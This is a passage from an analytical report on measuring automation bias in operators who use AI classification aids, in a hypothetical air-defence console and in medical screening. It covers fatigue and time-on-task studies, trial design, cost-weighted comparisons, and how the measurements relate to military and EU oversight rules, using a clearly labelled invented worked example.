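| Right cues rejected | 21% | 22% | 17% | 19% |

Smith and colleagues combine the two daytime groups, which puts accepted errors at 27 percent before the night and makes them appear to fall slightly with fatigue. The separate figures suggest that practice explains the fall, because the rate was high among operators doing the task for the first time and flat from the second session on. The statistical test was inconclusive about whether the rate changed.

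The operators' ability to tell targets from other objects and their readiness to report a target held steady overnight. Their trust in the aid fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, and they grew more confident in their own false alarms. A commander who uses confidence ratings to decide what to investigate would therefore get worse guidance at the end of the night. Because nobody worked without the aid at night, the experiment can't show whether the aid protected performance.

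Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018), in *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, found that students who had gone without sleep were more likely to skip a task's instructions than students who had slept at home. The life-support students may have behaved differently partly because they were explicitly warned to check each diagnosis.

### Time of day

The life-support students were short of sleep and also near the low point of the body's daily rhythm. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* (2015), Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested people on the same simulator at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping them up all night. The 5 a.m. group inspected the gauges more often. They also took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis than the correct one before it, while the 5 p.m. group did not.

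This did not clearly improve decisions. On average, only 17 percent of the repairs participants ordered for that fault were correct, and time of day made no significant difference to accuracy.

In a separate task, participants steered a moving target while watching for signals, including a red light that they had ten seconds to click. They caught 85 percent of the red lights at 5 p.m. and 64 percent at 5 a.m., but the difference appeared only when the steering was difficult. Performance on the other parts of the task did not get significantly worse. People seem to protect the work they consider important and do worse on the rest.

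Sleep loss also harms performance more at night than by day, about three times as much in a meta-analysis cited by Clegg and colleagues.

Comparisons of day and night shifts can miss the effects of fatigue if the workload differs. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a 2025 study of emergency radiology without an AI aid, found that the share of reports needing correction was no higher at night. But the radiologists had more time for each report at night, when they handled about 20 an hour, compared with 26 by day.

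### Time on task and rare events

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of time on task, analysed how 360 readers in England judged the mammograms of more than a million women during routine work. The study did not test an aid, and the readers chose their own pace and breaks. From the start of a session to the 200th case, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, and the average time per case from 74 to 55 seconds. Their d′ stayed about the same, while their cutoff for recall rose.

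Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant fall in cancers detected, but their data do not rule one out. They estimate that the odds of detection change by a factor of 0.998 for every five cases, with a 95 percent interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that interval compounds to between a 21 percent fall and a 3 percent rise in the odds. In a Norwegian study they describe, cancers detected fell by 5 percent over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19 percent, as one would expect from a rising cutoff.

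Rare targets shift the cutoff the same way. In the model that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour, people who seldom see a target keep the same d′, but they stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. In *Exploring Mechanisms Underlying Time-on-Task Effects in Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Carson, Menke and colleagues found a similar drift towards answering "no" in 68 people who verified targets and recognised images on three consecutive days. Hits fell, correct rejections rose and responses got faster. The team attributes these changes to a mixture of fatigue, learning and memory.

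On the air-defence console, an operator whose cutoff for calling a contact hostile rises over a quiet watch is likely to override more "hostile" labels, both right and wrong, and catch fewer of the aid's misses. The overall acceptance rate could rise or fall.

### Long sessions with an aid

The most direct test of automation use over a long, dull session is a drone simulation published in 2019. For two hours, 131 students supervised four aircraft with an aid that was either 60 or 86.7 percent accurate. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, the aid recommended whether to authorise a strike on tanks it had marked, and participants had 20 seconds to confirm or reverse the recommendation. Events came about twice a minute, slowly enough to bore participants, and task engagement dropped sharply.

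Bored participants confirmed fewer of the aid's recommendations on the harder task as time went on, especially when the aid was less accurate. With the less accurate aid, their accuracy was below its starting level from about 45 to 105 minutes, then recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they knew the session was nearly over. They also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes.

The study used the plain acceptance rate, without splitting it by whether the aid was right. With only two possible answers, the split can be recovered. If a is the aid's accuracy, D the share of recommendations accepted and T the team's accuracy, then

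share of right recommendations accepted = (D + T − 1 + a) ÷ 2a.

If D and T both fall while a stays the same, operators must be accepting fewer correct recommendations. Both were lower for much of the second hour, so participants were probably rejecting correct recommendations rather than getting better at spotting wrong ones, unless the unopened images account for both declines.

Two studies of AI aids that mark possible growths on live colonoscopy video had opposing results. Both measured how often doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, compared a doctor's first three procedures of the day with later ones. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 cohort study, compared early and late procedures within each half-day.

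| Procedures with an adenoma found | Early, no aid | Late, no aid | Early, with aid | Late, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |

In the first study the aid's benefit disappeared later in the day, while in the second the aid seemed to prevent a decline. Huang and colleagues suspect that doctors grew tired of the alerts. But a rough calculation from their published intervals gives p = 0.06 for the difference between the early and late benefits. Detection rates also don't show whether doctors dismissed alerts, and the order of procedures does not separate time on task from time of day. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* notes that afternoon results may depend on whether the doctor has worked all day or only the afternoon.

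### Why a short window may make fatigue worse

The tired life-support students avoided errors by spending about three extra seconds on each diagnosis, nearly a third of the console's ten-second window. An operator with a fixed window can't avoid errors this way. IOGP's *Fatigue Sheet Performance* (2019), guidance from an oil and gas industry body, points out that a quick decision has to be based on less evidence.

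The race model used earlier for response times shows how fatigue and time pressure could combine. In one case, the operator overrode a wrong "not hostile" label after 5.9 seconds. If that operator was rested, and fatigue slows the accumulation of all evidence by 15 percent, a tired operator would take 6.9 seconds to make the same override. Both would catch the error within a ten-second window, but only the rested operator would catch it within 6.5 seconds, and the tired one would have to guess or let the time run out.

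No published experiment seems to have varied both fatigue and the length of the decision window while operators used a classification aid. The red-light task comes close. It had a ten-second limit, and the loss at 5 a.m. appeared only under high load, but the limit never changed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a field study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose detection declined with time on task only when images arrived quickly. That study varied the pace but did not test an aid.

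The missing experiment would test rested and tired operators with both a short and a long window. As with any stressor, each of the four conditions needs a block without the aid. If extra care depends on extra time, tired operators should catch as many of the aid's errors as rested ones in the long window and fewer in the short one.

### Measuring across a shift

If an operator gets up at seven and starts work at eight, time awake, time on task and time of day all advance together. No analysis can separate their effects using data from one fixed shift. The experimenter has to stagger the starting times and compare operators who differ in only one of the three.

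| Effect to isolate | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | First or fourth hour of the watch | Clock time, hours awake |
| Sleep loss | 3 or 20 hours awake | Clock time, hour of the watch |
| Time of day | 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. | Hours awake, previous sleep, hour of the watch |
| Rare events | 2 or 20 percent of contacts hostile | All of the above |

The experimenter should spread planted errors evenly over the watch, at unpredictable moments. A four-hour watch at ten seconds per contact has 1,440 contacts, so an aid that is 95 percent accurate makes 72 errors, or 18 an hour. Eighteen errors are too few to judge one operator hour by hour, so the experimenter has to pool data across operators. The watch should continue for a while after the last scored contact, to keep a final burst of effort out of the data.

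For each contact, the record needs the clock time, the operator's hours awake and recent sleep, and the time and number of cases since the last break. It also needs a rule for what counts as a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break, then repeated the analysis with thresholds from 10 minutes to 8 hours.

The analysis should then fit acceptance against time on task separately for right and wrong labels. One logistic regression can do both:

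log-odds of acceptance = b₀ + b₁W + b₂T + b₃(W × T) + operator + case,

where T is the time on task and W is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The slope over time is b₂ for right labels and b₂ + b₃ for wrong ones. The last two terms allow for differences among operators and cases. The trend need not be a straight line. In the mammogram data, recall rates fell fastest at the start of a session, so the model let the slope change after 20 and 40 cases.

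These invented figures, for an aid that is 90 percent accurate, show why the two slopes have to be separate.

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | All labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Fourth hour, operator defers more | 98% | 56% | 93.8% |
| Fourth hour, operator defers less | 88% | 24% | 81.6% |
| Fourth hour, operator tells right from wrong less well | 90% | 54% | 86.4% |

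In the last row, overall acceptance falls even though the operator accepts more of the aid's errors. An analyst who plotted only the final column would conclude that the operator had become more sceptical.

Learning can look like fatigue or hide it, as the sonar data show. Operators should practise until their results level off, and the sets of cases should rotate so that each set appears equally often in every hour. If the trial includes day and night sessions, half of the operators should start with each. In the mammogram study, one group of readers saw the cases in reverse order, and the same trends appeared, so easier cases late in the session can't explain them. Testing operators again after a night's sleep provides another check, since fatigue should wear off and learning should mostly remain.

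An aid can change how tired operators get, which complicates the comparison with unaided operators. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a Japanese trial in which staff performing heart scans did more examinations a day with AI help and still rated their fatigue lower. Aided and unaided operators six hours into a shift may not be equally tired, so the experimenter should ask them for a sleepiness rating in every block.

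### What simulators, exercises and logs can supply

An agency can't keep a duty crew awake for a day and then plant wrong labels on a live weapon system. Even in a laboratory, studying sleep loss is expensive and requires supervision. Smith and colleagues paid each participant $525, watched them by webcam during the sessions and made sure that someone alert took them home. They excluded five of the 41 participants because they couldn't confirm that those five had stayed awake. The operators were available only during a short training period, which ruled out a second night without the aid.

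Simulators are the right place to test how fatigue and the length of the decision window interact, although one night without sleep is a poor substitute for weeks of broken sleep or months of uneventful watches.

Exercises with real crews on their normal shifts fill part of that gap. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues proposed that organisations test whether staff recognise deliberate mistakes in AI advice. To measure the effect of fatigue, an agency would hold these drills at different points in the shift, without announcing the time.

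Routine logs cover far more shifts than any experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI agents, suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. This pattern justifies a closer look but is weak evidence of carelessness. The mammogram readers sped up by a quarter with no significant loss of detection, and the sonar operators finished their last session half an hour faster than their first aided one without getting worse. Logs can show a decline in checking only if they include cases with a known answer, such as the threat images that airports already project into baggage scans.

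The effects of fatigue also need to be measured rather than assumed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains software to divide cases between a person and an AI system, using a simulated person who warms up and then makes more errors as the workload accumulates. The mammogram readers' d′ stayed steady, which does not fit that pattern, and an agency that scheduled its staff according to the simulation might impose breaks that do no good.

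*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends moving staff between aided and unaided versions of the same task to limit fatigue. If an agency randomised the order of these rotations and logged the decisions, it could compare aided and unaided decisions at every hour of the shift, using work its operators already do.

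## Judging whether the result is good enough

After a trial, someone has to use the error counts to decide whether to put the aid into service, change the display or give operators more time. They need something to compare the counts with, and agreement on how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

### Comparing the team with the alternatives

Suppose an operator at the air-defence console judges 2,000 contacts, 100 of them hostile, with ten seconds for each. The aid alone misses five hostile contacts and wrongly labels 95 harmless ones "hostile". The operator corrects 38 of those false alarms but also rejects four correct "hostile" labels, and accepts every "not hostile" label, including the five wrong ones. The team therefore has nine misses and 57 false alarms.

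The operator had four more misses but 38 fewer false alarms. This is an improvement if a miss is less than 9.5 times as harmful as a false alarm (38 ÷ 4 = 9.5).

The experimenter also needs to know how the operator performs without the aid. Suppose that on 2,000 equally difficult contacts without labels, again with ten seconds each, the operator misses 40 attackers and raises 190 false alarms. That gives a d′ of about 1.53. The best-operator formula uses this value to predict how well an equally able operator could do by using the labels perfectly. The table counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1, 5 or 20.

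| | Misses | False alarms | Total, miss = 1 | Total, miss = 5 | Total, miss = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 40 | 190 | 230 | 390 | 990 |
| Aid alone | 5 | 95 | 100 | 120 | 195 |
| Team | 9 | 57 | 66 | 102 | 237 |
| Best use of both | Varies with cost | Varies with cost | 47 | 99 | 184 |

If a miss counts as 5, the operator lowers the aid's total by 18 points and the best operator would lower it by 21, so training the operator to use the labels better would gain little. If a miss counts as 20, the operator makes the total worse, and even the best operator would lower it by only 11 points. A better aid or a longer window would then be more promising than more training.

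The first total also shows that plain accuracy is a poor measure when targets are rare. Someone who called every contact harmless would make 100 errors, as many as the aid, but would miss every attacker.

All the human figures must be measured with the same decision window. If the operator had unlimited time in the unaided block, the aid would look less useful than it is on the job, and the best-use figure would be based on an ability the operator doesn't have in ten seconds.

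The break-even ratio of 9.5 is also very uncertain, because it depends on only four rejected correct labels. An exact 95 percent interval for the share of the 42 overrides that were mistaken runs from 2.7 to 22.6 percent, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 37. If the agency considers one miss as bad as five false alarms, the operator probably helps, but an operator whose overrides did no net good or harm by that measure would still do at least this well about 15 percent of the time. If the proportion of mistaken overrides stayed the same, it would take roughly 110 overrides, or more than 5,000 contacts, to settle whether the operator helps.

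An operator and an aid working together can outperform either one alone and still not be safe enough. If the agency requires that fewer than 10 percent of attackers get through, missing nine of 100 doesn't show that the team meets the requirement, because the confidence interval runs from 4 to 16 percent.

### When a shortfall counts as bias

The operator in this example accepted 57 false "hostile" labels. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best operator would accept only 21 of them, so this operator seems to have a serious automation bias. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best operator would accept 58, and there is no sign of bias. An experimenter who never told the operator how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm can't choose between these conclusions.

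Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that any decision experiment can attribute poor performance to bias only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response. Participants need to know which answers they can give, how the experimenter will score them, and enough about how the evidence relates to the truth to estimate probabilities. The experimenter should then compare their choices with the best response to that information, which may differ from the answer that turned out to be right. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry.

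Few experiments met this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The standard applied to the tasks in 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Only seven of the 39 consistently scored answers by the same rule they used to reward participants. Research practice may have improved since 2021, but many claims about over-reliance come from that period.

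For participants who do know the task, Hullman and colleagues divide the loss in performance into four parts that an experimenter could look for at the console.

| Source of loss | Example at the console | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting beliefs | The operator thinks half of the contacts are hostile, when 5 percent are | Ask what share the operator expected |
| Evidence not taken in | The operator has no time to read the altitude | Run an unaided block with the same window |
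| Evidence badly combined | The operator gives the label too little weight | Ask how likely the contact is to be hostile, before and after the label |
| Wrong action for the belief | The operator thinks an attack is 30 percent likely and answers "not hostile", though a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm | Compare the stated probability with the answer |

In the last row, the operator should answer "hostile" whenever the probability is above one in six. Asking for probabilities takes time, so those questions belong in a different block from the one that measures acceptance. Participants may also have misunderstood the instructions, and this can look like any of the four.

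Hullman and colleagues' rational decision-maker uses all the information on the screen, while the best operator in the table is limited to the d′ that the real operator achieved in ten seconds. The gap between those two benchmarks is the loss from evidence that the operator could not read or use in time. A longer window or a clearer display might recover some of that loss. Counting it as automation bias would wrongly attribute an effect of the time limit to the operator.

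The standard can conflict with the earlier advice to tell participants only what real operators will know, since radar crews may not know how common attackers are or how accurate the aid is. A trial that follows that advice can still show how many errors will get through, but supporting a claim about bias requires a second group that has the full information.

An experiment can also define a best response without giving probabilities, as Skitka's did with gauges that participants knew were always right. But if an experiment includes a second task, participants also need to know how much that task counts. Otherwise, they might reasonably neglect the gauges to do well on the second task.

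### Independent judgments and a tie-breaker

In the comparisons so far, one operator sees the aid's label and decides. *Beyond AI advice* simulates a different arrangement, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second unaided person decides.

In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than showing the advice to one person, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 percentage points (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27). People mostly ignored advice that contradicted their own answer, adopting it only 34 percent of the time when it was right. A tie-breaker, who has no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI about twice as often when it was right.

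But the tree is worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was right, the tree's decisions were correct 10.4 percentage points more often than those of people given the AI's advice, but when the AI was wrong, they were correct 11.9 points less often. Nobody in the tree can defer to the AI's label, but if the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, that mistake becomes the final decision. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. An agency that keeps operators mainly to catch the AI's errors could therefore let more of them through by choosing the tree for its overall accuracy.

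The judgment also depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose two operators with the unaided results in the earlier table worked in a tree with the aid, and everyone's mistakes were independent. They would leave about 18 misses and 36 false alarms, which is fewer errors than the team's 66. But if a miss counts as much as five false alarms, their weighted total is 128, worse than both the team and the aid alone. The tree beats the team only if a miss has less than about 2.2 times the weight of a false alarm. The operators could reduce the misses by answering "hostile" more readily, so the agency should tune their cutoffs before rejecting the arrangement.

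The extra accuracy takes more time. Across the ten datasets, 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a second person. If each judgment at the console takes the full ten seconds, the average contact would take 12 to 15 seconds of operators' time, and each disputed contact would take 20 seconds to resolve. Two operators could judge every contact at once and keep the decision within ten seconds, but this would double the staff time.

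A short window weakens the tree in another way, because the tree relies on people who can judge the case without help. The tree did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all from a hotel-review task in which unaided people were right 51 percent of the time. If an operator can't do better than chance in ten seconds, adding a second operator with the same time limit will not help.

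### What official texts require

Measurements like these could help to show whether an organisation meets its legal duties, but the main official texts set no pass mark.

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum review time or maximum rate of accepted errors. The policy's scope is also disputed, since Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

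A trial can't establish how much judgment is appropriate, but an unaided d′ near zero in the operational window would show that operators have no real opportunity to exercise judgment. A reviewer could easily confirm from logs that a system enforces a minimum delay, such as the proposed five seconds, but the logs wouldn't show whether operators can judge a target in that time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the operator's abilities. Besides the provisions on automation bias and overrides described earlier, it requires providers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and detect anomalies. A questionnaire could test whether they "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still show it. The opening requirement, that people can oversee the system "effectively"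 while it is in use, is closer to something a trial can measure.

These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the main list of high-risk uses and, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, until 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to the EU's harmonised standards, so a standard on human oversight could eventually supply the missing test. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

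For remote biometric identification, the rule that two people must separately confirm a match is easier to check. An auditor can look in the log for two decisions and find out whether the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's decision. A trial can then measure how much the second review helps. If each reviewer accepts 60 percent of false matches, both will accept 36 percent if their mistakes are independent, and 60 percent if they always make the same mistakes.

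The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons also address automation bias. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December from the talks' expert group, states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 draft that had "detect, correct or mitigate". The December draft dropped "detect", the word that most clearly called for measurement, but it also recommends testing that includes realistic simulations.

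The draft may not cover the console. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system that fires only after an operator presses a key doesn't seem to fit that description, even if the operator accepts every label, but a system that fires unless the operator stops it could fit.

Its legal force is also weak. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Another United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states at a November conference decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled legal status. *UN arms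 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

The wording of the standard affects what a measurement can show. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the peace organisation WILPF, the US delegation rejected "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An operator who accepts every wrong label may be acting in good faith, so a count of accepted errors could not by itself show a breach of that standard.

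More than 50 countries have endorsed a separate, US-led political declaration on military AI, which says states should train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. A trial before and after the training could show whether it works, which attendance records can't.

In general, a measurement can provide evidence of failure more easily than proof of compliance.

| Text | Result that would count against compliance | What the text leaves open |
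|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators can't tell the classes apart in the operational window | How much judgment is appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Operators accept wrong labels as often as right ones | How many accepted errors are too many |
| UN draft, December 2025 | A practical change to the display or window would cut accepted errors, and the state has not made it | What counts as "possible" |

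The result in the second row would be evidence that the operators' review isn't effective oversight, and the provider or employer would have to change the system or the time allowed for review. The operators may not be at fault, since accepting every classification is sometimes the best policy.

### A reporting template

A reader can check a verdict only if the report includes the conditions and counts behind it. The template below is filled in for the invented trial. Its exact 95 percent intervals apply to one operator, not to the rest of the crew.

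| Item | Entry for the invented trial |
|---|---|
| Decision window | 10 seconds from the label's appearance to the key press; no timeouts |
| Advice order | Label shown with the contact; separate unaided block with the same window |
| Prevalence | 100 of 2,000 contacts hostile (5%) |
| Aid accuracy | 95% on hostile contacts and 95% on harmless ones |
| What the operator knew | Prevalence, aid accuracy, and that a miss counts as five false alarms |
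| Number of aid errors | 95 false alarms and 5 misses, from the aid's test records |
| Accepted errors | False alarms: 57 of 95, or 60% (49–70%). Misses: 5 of 5, or 100% (48–100%) |
| Correct classifications rejected | "Hostile": 4 of 95, or 4% (1–10%). "Not hostile": 0 of 1,805 |
| Operators and hours on task | One operator; 11.1 hours in eight daytime sessions of 83 minutes, half of them unaided |
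| Weighted total of errors | Operator alone 390, aid alone 120, team 102, best use of both 99 |
| Break-even cost of a miss | 9.5 false alarms (3.4–37) |
| Verdict | The operator probably improves on the aid, but the break-even interval includes the agreed cost of five. Extend the trial before relying on the improvement |
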